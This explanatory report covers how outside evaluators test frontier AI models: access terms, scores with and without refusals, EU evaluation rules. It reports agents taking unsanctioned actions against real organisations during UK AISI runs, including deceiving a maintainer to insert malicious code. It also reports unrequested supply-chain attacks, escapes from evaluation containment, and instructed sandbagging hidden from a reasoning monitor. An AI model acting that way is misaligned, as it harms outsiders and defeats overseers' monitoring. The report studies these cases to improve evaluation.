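| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

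CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on because the test isn't public.

In May, CAISI had similarly corrected DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro, which put the model about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI's choice of tests is also open to dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant. Critics can at least rerun the public tests when a model's weights are open.

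CAISI tested the finished GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, not a base model or a version without refusals. The refusals don't seem to have lowered its ExploitBench score, because the model never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. It did refuse most openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone who hosts the weights can bypass the safeguards.

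Kimi K3 shows why access to weights matters for evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, when Moonshot was hosting it and had not yet published the weights. Because of the hosting setup, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests and estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for other models. UK AISI planned to test it on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were published.

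Results can be inexact even when evaluators don't need permission to access a model. GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench in the Kimi K3 assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report, probably because the setups differed. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI also accepts that it may slightly underestimate open models' best performance because it didn't tune them for its tests.

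### What open weights leave unsettled about closed models

Findings about open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM-5.2 may not apply to Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which were trained on different data and in different ways. Nobody outside their developers can check how far the findings apply. Evaluators also can't use open weights to measure how a closed product's classifiers, router or hidden system prompt affect its score.

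Open models also trail the closed ones that worry governments most. The Decoder reports that UK AISI put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. An evaluator who could test only open models would discover a dangerous ability months after a closed model first had it. That would help in judging how soon the ability will be widely available, but it would be too late to inform decisions about whether to release the closed model or how well to protect it.

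Even CAISI's comparison depended on the developers of the closed models. CAISI could fill in the table's GLM-5.2 column without anyone's permission, but to test the American models without their classifiers, it needed access that the public doesn't have. Readers have to trust that the versions it received were otherwise the same as those on sale.

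## Pre-release tests with safeguards removed

CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with the full abilities of the American models only because the American developers had switched off their classifiers for CAISI. Other evaluators have had similar access, sometimes before a model's release. The terms of access vary widely between developers, and outsiders know them mostly from what the developers choose to report.

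### What evaluators received

The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the access that eight developers had each given outside testers to one recent model. Many of the details come from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access any evaluator had |
|---|---|---|
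| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Ordinary model, safety filters off |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Pre-release snapshot, filters not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not specified | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
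| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

xAI comes out best in both columns, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they received. Google did not name its evaluators either. OpenAI named nine, including CAISI and UK AISI, and reported three kinds of access to GPT-5: the ordinary API with its filters on, the API with its filters off, and a helpful-only or base model. The table shows only the best that any one evaluator had. The other eight may have had much less, and the one with the deepest access may not have been the one with the most time. The survey also has a single answer for helpful-only and base models, although a base model is a much poorer guide to what the finished product can do.

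Charnock and colleagues put the testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week in one place and at one week in another. UK AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had a pre-release version. Both were looking for misaligned behaviour, and a model with its refusal training intact is the right one for that. The short testing time is therefore a bigger concern here than the lack of any mention of a helpful-only version.

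Pre-release tests can also finish after a developer's own staff are widely using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this happened with the outside tests of GPT-5. xAI and Z.ai said that their outside tests finished before wide internal deployment.

Developers have also given such access to each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, for which each company had relaxed some of its safeguards. The two companies are direct competitors, so the fear of losing trade secrets doesn't always prevent this kind of access.

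Government institutes get access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI needed OpenAI's protections switched on because it was testing a finished product. Early access still helped because it gave the team time to learn how the system was built.

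By September 2026, one evaluator had nearly all the access a capability tester could want, short of seeing a model's internals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the pre-release model, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with the classifiers off. UK AISI had more difficulty examining how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, because the API often left out the summaries of that reasoning, up to 80% of them in long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent in this area, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

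### GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without refusals

OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI published two scores for each test, one unadjusted and one adjusted to count every refusal, and every safe but incomplete answer, as correct. The threshold, which is based on the performance of human experts, is the score that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

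| Test | Threshold | Score as run | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, published lab methods (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished lab methods (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjusted score is the upper limit from the earlier example with 40 refusals, which assumes the model could have solved every task it declined. It is not the score Astra would get without its refusal training. On three of the tests, the verdict is the same either way because both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

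On the tacit knowledge test, which covers practical details that people seldom learn from publications, whether Astra reaches the threshold depends entirely on how the evaluator treats refusals. The percentages match 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so Astra seems to have declined about 16 questions that it might have answered correctly. It needed ten of those to reach the threshold. An evaluator who excluded the refusals would report 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same run can therefore be reported as 63%, 86% or 90%, and only the first figure suggests that Astra knows less than the experts.

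OpenAI cautiously treats the model as over the threshold. But a model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100%, so a model that refuses more than its predecessor can score higher even if it is no more capable. OpenAI acknowledges something like this when it attributes the very large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

Testing a helpful-only version gives a measured score in place of these limits. OpenAI does this for its next level of danger, Critical, which covers helping experts develop a new kind of biological threat. Neither the standard Astra nor the helpful-only version reached OpenAI's threshold on any of three tests. On predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the standard version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, with a threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version did slightly better on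 predicting which cells a group of coronaviruses can enter, scoring 0.45 against 0.42, with a threshold of 0.75. It also did better on a test about viruses that infect bacteria, where lower is better, scoring 12.58 against 13.13, with a threshold of 9.40.

The safeguards changed the result by up to 27 points on questions that Astra often refused. Where OpenAI had a helpful-only version to compare, the differences were small, went in both directions, and may well be due to chance. SecureBio instead excluded refusals from its virology test and reported that the pre-release model answered 57.8% of the remaining questions correctly.

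Switching off safeguards does not reveal what a model can do if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. When OpenAI also told them to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of the sandbagged answers from Sol but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. Both models were following instructions, so this isn't evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord. But an evaluator who had turned off every classifier and could read the model's reasoning could still record a score that was too low.

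### Publishing both scores

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to test two versions of a model and report both results. The pre-mitigation version refuses nothing and should be at least as capable as the finished model on harmless subjects. The post-mitigation version is the one released to the public, with refusal training and filters. Pre-mitigation scores estimate how much damage someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, while post-mitigation scores indicate how well the safeguards work. Either set of scores alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model.

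| | The finished model reliably refuses | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but its successor will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe behind a restricted API, if the developer protects the weights from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

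If a developer published only the finished model's refusals, readers could not tell whether the model was harmless or was dangerous and depended on its safeguards, the two cases in the left-hand cells.

In early 2025 few companies reported enough to place their models in this table. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI came closest, with a detailed comparison of both versions of its o1 model. Google had published dangerous-capability results only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused, and had not reported results for the finished model. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results for either version. Independent evaluators had mostly tested finished models through an API, possibly because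 they had no other access.

Some of these results could help an attacker if published. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to give the full results to approved government bodies and to tell the public at least whether the model crossed a set threshold. That seems sensible, although the public would then depend on the government body to notice a badly run test.

The post-mitigation score is harder to interpret. If testers just ask dangerous questions directly, a high refusal rate shows only that the safeguards stop direct requests. Someone with a good jailbreak, wording that gets round the safeguards, will get more answers, and Bowen and colleagues accept that any such score is only a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do. A developer would therefore need to publish how hard its testers tried along with the two scores. Otherwise a weak attack would make the gap between the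 scores look larger, and the safeguards stronger, than they are.

### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

Bowen and colleagues focus mainly on a user who asks for something dangerous and a model that either helps or refuses. In July 2026, during a routine capability test, UK AISI found agents attacking outsiders without being asked to.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to seek approval for it, but a human maintainer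 refused. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online.

UK AISI's set-up contributed to the agents' overstepping. Some prompts contained an error that made the task seem impossible within the permitted limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems that were out of bounds. But UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary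 before.

The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, through general monitoring rather than monitoring of the test itself. They stopped every run within an hour.

These tests measured ability, and UK AISI had good reasons for switching the classifiers off. But a classifier that blocks a customer's attack can also block one the model starts by itself. When a developer switches it off for an evaluator, the evaluator has to replace both protections with other safeguards.

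### Tendency and ability

UK AISI then tested for this behaviour deliberately, using GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The classifiers were off again, but this time the test ran entirely in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results UK AISI published in September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks were outside the task UK AISI had set.

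If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% intervals would be about 18 to 43% for Astra and 2 to 17% for Sol. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

UK AISI wanted to know what Astra tends to do, but a count of completed attacks also depends on what it can do. If a model attempts an attack in a share *a* of runs and succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the share of runs with a completed attack is

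*a* × *s*.

Suppose that Astra and Sol both attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, they would complete attacks in 29.1% and 6.3% of runs, almost exactly the published figures, without any difference in their tendency to attack. Astra is certainly the more capable of the two. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on long simulated attacks. UK AISI also found that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, which does suggest a stronger tendency. Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would show how much stronger that tendency is.

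Unclear instructions may explain some of the 29.2%. When UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

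According to UK AISI, the test's main weakness is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. The result is also weak evidence about the released product, which has classifiers that are meant to block this kind of activity. It is more relevant to settings where people run the model without classifiers, such as a developer's own offices or an evaluator's servers.

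OpenAI's tests were more favourable to Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding but worse when it has a hard hacking task and a forbidden way to complete it. Someone who read only OpenAI's figure would not have known about the worse behaviour on hacking tasks.

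In December UK AISI published a test of whether models could gain administrative control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few runs, the true success rates could be as low as about 75%.

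UK AISI had told the models to break into networks, so these results, including Astra's 100%, show what the models can do when someone asks and nothing stops them. The 29.2% in September measured how often Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested. Calling either figure Astra's "attack rate" without explaining this difference would mislead readers.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI regards the December scores as minimum capabilities, because the models might have scored higher if more effort had gone into testing them. But the network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. It had no security staff to respond, one standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. The scores are a minimum for this network, and a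 well-defended company might still stop the same model.

### Misuse and containment

To guard against misuse by a tester or someone with a tester's stolen login, Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use with outside auditors. Companies can make accounts expire automatically, give testers only the access their task requires, and log who connected and what they did. They can also screen testers and, for the most sensitive work, bring them on site.

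Logging conflicts with another promise developers make to evaluators. Google, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they neither logged nor retained evaluators' inputs and outputs, and Anthropic also uses settings that prevent storage. This protects the evaluators' test questions, which would lose their value if they ended up in training data. But a developer can't detect misuse from prompts it hasn't recorded. The evaluator could keep the full record itself and agree to share it with the developer after an incident. UK AISI was able to work out what had happened in July because it had transcripts to review.

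Containment has to protect outsiders from the model as well. After July, UK AISI announced finer controls on what its cyber ranges can reach and said that staff would have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and extra checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It advises assuming that a capable model may overstep, and limiting in advance what it could do if it did. AISI's *Blog* lists a further update, dated 1 October, on security changes and remaining work. OpenAI promised in August to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

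Some of these precautions make a test less realistic. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't download a tool may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. In December it ran every test with the internet off, and the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools. An isolated range can evidently still reveal a dangerous ability in models this capable. A weaker model's failure in isolation would be harder to interpret, and the evaluator might have to supply approved tools in advance.

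The July runs are a weak argument for leaving such tests to developers, because developers' own tests have failed to contain models. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security also notes that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations. The danger comes from running a capable model without safeguards in a badly contained test, whoever runs it. But each additional evaluator adds another place where containment can fail, which is a reason to set minimum security standards before granting access.

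### Trade secrets and staff time

Evaluators could also leak a developer's secrets. A model's internal values can reveal some of them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The usual remedies are non-disclosure agreements and an API that lets evaluators run deeper tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

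*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) covers the risks of remote access in more detail, including theft by foreign governments. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's offices, but consider this unfeasible for now. They discuss alternatives such as secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where an evaluator's test and a developer's model can run together without either side seeing the other's data. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

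Much of this concerns access to a model's internals, which unrevised access doesn't require. The developer must still reveal its system prompt and which layers were running. A tester who can compare answers with a classifier on and off will also learn something about where the classifier fails. An attacker could use that information, but a confidentiality agreement can cover it, and people who test safeguards already handle similar information.

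Supporting outside tests also takes staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, build security controls and answer questions, often just before a release, when they are busiest. OpenAI had nine outside groups to support for GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting standard terms so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch. Making a helpful-only version takes extra work too, but a developer that already makes one for its own tests only has to share it safely.

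### Release dates and changing versions

An evaluator with a week can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it usually can't design a new test, build a suitable harness or repeat a run that went wrong. In the December results, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a single machine could complete fewer than four runs one after another in a week. Running many copies at once helps, but if the first batch exposes a mistake in the set-up, the evaluator has lost nearly two days.

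More testing time may delay a release, which developers resist. Charnock and colleagues still favour longer periods, and the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers can reduce the delay by letting testers start earlier, on an unfinished version. Access can also continue after release, but any later results come too late to influence the release decision.

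Starting early creates a different problem, because the developer may keep training the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that even over 20 business days, a model may change so much that the results no longer apply to the version the public receives. If further training made the model better at writing exploits, an early test would miss that.

The remedy is to test twice. OpenAI gave GPT-5's evaluators both early versions and the final release candidates. Sonnet 4.5's evaluators shared their first findings with Anthropic, which repeated the work on the snapshots and the final model. This saves the evaluators time but leaves the last and most relevant measurement to the developer. xAI took the simplest course and reported that it released the same version that had gone through the final round of safety tests.

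When a second full round isn't possible, the evaluator could repeat a few of the most important tasks on the final version. The statistical comparison that Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed for public APIs might also work here, if the developer kept the tested version running and let both versions answer the same prompts with classifiers off. It could detect a change, but not show whether the change made the model more dangerous.

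### Abilities of a helpful-only version

A developer cannot always use an earlier stage of the finished model as the helpful-only version. Bowen and colleagues explain that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, in which case no version without refusals ever existed. The developer then has to make one. The additional training can change more than the refusals. It might damage an unrelated skill, making the version look less capable than the finished model, or include extra practice in a dangerous subject, making it look more capable.

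The Astra scores could reflect small changes of this kind or chance. To find out which, a developer could run both versions several times on harmless tasks that neither refuses, such as ordinary programming or chemistry. If the scores match, the extra training probably didn't affect general ability. If the helpful-only version does worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are likely to be too low as well. The check could miss an effect on virology that doesn't appear in programming, but it is inexpensive and an evaluator can run it without the developer's help.

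When OpenAI had scores from both versions on the protein test, it reported the higher one. This is the right choice for a capability evaluation, because a success by either version shows that the model has the skill. If the two scores differ only by chance, reporting the higher one slightly overstates the model's ability, which is better in a safety test than understating it.

An evaluator should also check that a version described as helpful-only answers the test questions. Meta's models "without guardrails" kept refusing, and a label such as "low-refusal" could mean one refusal in a hundred or one in five. If the evaluator counts refusals on the actual test questions, readers can see whether the published score measures the model's capability or is only a lower limit on it.

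## European Union rules on access for evaluators

Until recently, developers of closed models decided whether outsiders could test those models without safeguards. Now the European Commission, the European Union's executive, can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine one that refuses. This power comes from the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and a regulation of July 2026 lists what the Commission may ask for. A voluntary code covers the evaluators that developers choose themselves.

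### When the Commission can demand access

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different kinds of task. The most advanced are classed as models "with systemic risk" and face stricter rules, because they could cause harm on a very large scale.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act currently allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. The AI Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold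 a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The power is therefore meant for investigating specific concerns about a model rather than routinely testing every model before release.

The Commission can impose fines under Article 101 within five years of the conduct. A request for access restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, such as keeping the model off the market. A developer about to release a model would probably fear a delayed release more than a fine some years later.

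The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The regulation on access entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce a request for access, so it could evaluate a model without outsiders knowing.

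### What the Commission can ask for

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms of access in four paragraphs.

Under the first, the Commission must issue a formal decision that specifies the deadline and the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how many requests the system can handle in a given time). These requirements matter because some evaluations need many replies. Yue and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each of the 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems, which takes about 210,000 replies. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on commercial access may prevent statistically significant results.

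The second paragraph lists what access may include. The regulation doesn't define the terms, so the right-hand column below gives a plausible reading of each.

| Form of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface | Send prompts and read replies |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the developer keeps in-house |
| Source code | Read the software around the model, including any rewriter or router |
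| Model weights | Run the model without the provider, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which model answers and what happens to a prompt on the way |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during an interaction | See and change what the model is working with partway through a task |

Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees", and the Commission can go beyond that. A developer would therefore find it hard to claim that it can't provide something its own staff use every day. OpenAI's staff tested a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, so the Commission could ask for the same version. The article doesn't clearly oblige a developer to make a helpful-only model if it has none. But if the Commission had the weights, its experts could try to train the model not to refuse.

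The access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which limits what the Commission can demand from a developer. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights if it only wanted to check a provider's paperwork.

The most useful clause for evaluators, in the same paragraph, requires providers to ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It applies to every request, whatever form of access the Commission chose, and makes the provider responsible for removing obstacles that the Commission may not know about. This would have mattered for the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, because evaluators can't ask a company to remove limits that nobody outside it has noticed.

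How much interference counts as material will depend on the test. Classifiers stopped Fable 5.1 on most SRE Bench tasks, which would impede an evaluation under any interpretation of the rules. A classifier that stops one task in a thousand probably wouldn't impede one, unless the evaluation was run specifically for that task.

Under the third paragraph, the Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects the test questions, but the Commission would then have to keep its own records in case something went wrong.

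The provider must give access to all the elements of the model needed for the evaluation, without undue delay and within the deadline. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. The regulation sets no minimum length for the testing period, although the Commission could set one as a condition in its decision.

### Who may test for the Commission

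The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use the Union's ordinary procurement procedures.

To judge whether experts are independent, the Commission has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, and whether it has appointed them before. It also has to consider their contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, but the rule on contracts could rule out many experienced testers. Few people have tested closed models without safeguards, and most of those outside government, such as SecureBio, which had some of the deepest access to GPT-6 Astra, did it by arrangement with the developers. If such an arrangement counts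 as a contractual relationship, the Commission would have to consider it even when the model being tested belongs to a competitor. A strict approach would leave mainly academics and people from government institutes.

Experts must also declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission assesses before it appoints them. The provider can object in writing but can't veto an appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

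Researchers who are worried about a model can get access to it under Article 92 only if the Commission decides to evaluate it and appoints them.

### Whether this reaches prompt revision

Neither Article 2 nor the rest of the regulation mentions prompt revision, so any claim that the Commission can have it switched off is an interpretation of the text, though a fairly strong one.

The best argument rests on the clause about constraints. If a rewriter changes prompts before they reach the model, the evaluator can't choose what the model receives. If the evaluation measures what the underlying model can do, an effect as large as the one rewriting had on the scores of Alibaba's image and video generators is surely material. It shouldn't matter that the developer added the rewriter to help customers, because the clause covers constraints based on their effect, not their purpose.

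A score raised by a provider's prompt rewriter is wrong for a test of the model. The provider could answer that the rewriter impedes nothing because it improves the results, but that would be a good answer only for a test of the finished product.

The clause on employees supports the same reading, because whoever built the rewriter must have been able to send the model a prompt without it, at least during development. The Commission can also avoid the argument by demanding, in its decision, access with prompt revision off and the system prompt disclosed. Article 2 already requires the Commission to specify components and conditions.

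One obstacle is that Article 92 covers models, while a prompt rewriter may belong to the product built around the model, which the AI Act treats separately as an AI system. But this distinction helps an evaluator who only wants to avoid the rewriter, because if the rewriter isn't part of the model, access to the model means access without the rewriter.

The distinction is a bigger obstacle for evaluators who want to examine the rewriter itself, for instance to read its instructions or see which requests it changes into harmless ones. Access to source code and hosting infrastructure might cover this, but a provider could argue that the Commission may request them only as far as they concern the model. If the rewriter is itself a general-purpose model, as GPT-4 was for DALL-E 3, the Commission could evaluate that model separately. In a system like Gemini 3 Pro Image, which reasons in text before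 generating an image, it may be impossible to separate the model from the product.

The other obstacle is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models may not cover image generators. This is more serious because prompt revision is most common in those systems. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that only makes images may be too narrow to qualify. At least two companies known for image models, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, have signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models. This suggests that they expect the rules to apply to them, but signing the code doesn't determine whether the Act covers their image models.

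Even if an image generator qualifies, the Commission may have limited grounds for testing it. The Commission can investigate systemic risk only in models that belong to the stricter class. For other general-purpose models, it can only check compliance with duties that mostly concern documentation and copyright. It might have no basis for testing whether an image generator could produce convincing fake photographs of politicians. This reading of the rules is therefore stronger for large language models than for image generators, the products that rewrite prompts most.

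### The voluntary Code of Practice

Article 92 applies when the Commission has a particular reason to test a model. For routine evaluations, the main European text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains its rules on outside testing and applies only to models with systemic risk.

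Signing the code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which takes less paperwork than proving it another way. In September 2026 the page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list. The Act still binds companies that haven't signed if they offer their models in the Union, and the Commission can use Article 92 against them too.

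The chapter sets a demanding standard for elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging. Its examples include more computing time per answer, tools, better prompts and further training. At the least, testers have to match two things:

- what the people likely to misuse the model could get out of it
- the way customers are likely to use it, with equivalent tools and software around it.

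A test of what a thief could do with stolen weights therefore has to run without classifiers, and a test of what a customer's coding agent could do needs a good harness. Under this rule, ARC Prize's Standard score for GPT-6 Astra would probably not be an adequate estimate of the model's capability, because customers could use the features that raised the score.

Testing teams must get, as appropriate, "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". They may also need the model's written reasoning, its internal values, the system prompt and the results of past tests. They should have enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower an estimate of capability. Such refusals are why GPT-6 Astra has several possible scores on tacit knowledge. Teams should also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse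 the tests, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Two months after the code came out, the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week.

These terms apply to the developer's own testers and to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must normally bring in before a model goes on the market. Developers may not store or analyse the external evaluators' prompts and results without their express permission.

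After release, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, including both versions' reasoning where available. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may not train on the test data without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct. They can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse.

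### A gap in "fewest safety mitigations"

The *Safety and Security Chapter*'s examples of safety mitigations include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. An evaluator given the version with the fewest mitigations should therefore face neither classifiers nor trained refusals, provided that a version without them exists.

The examples do not include prompt revision, which fits the category only in part. DALL-E 3's rewriter removed the names of public figures as a safety measure, but it also added scenery, which had no safety purpose. A developer could remove every safety measure, keep a rewriter that only adds scenery or a hidden system prompt that only sets the length and tone of answers, and still claim to have provided the version with the fewest mitigations.

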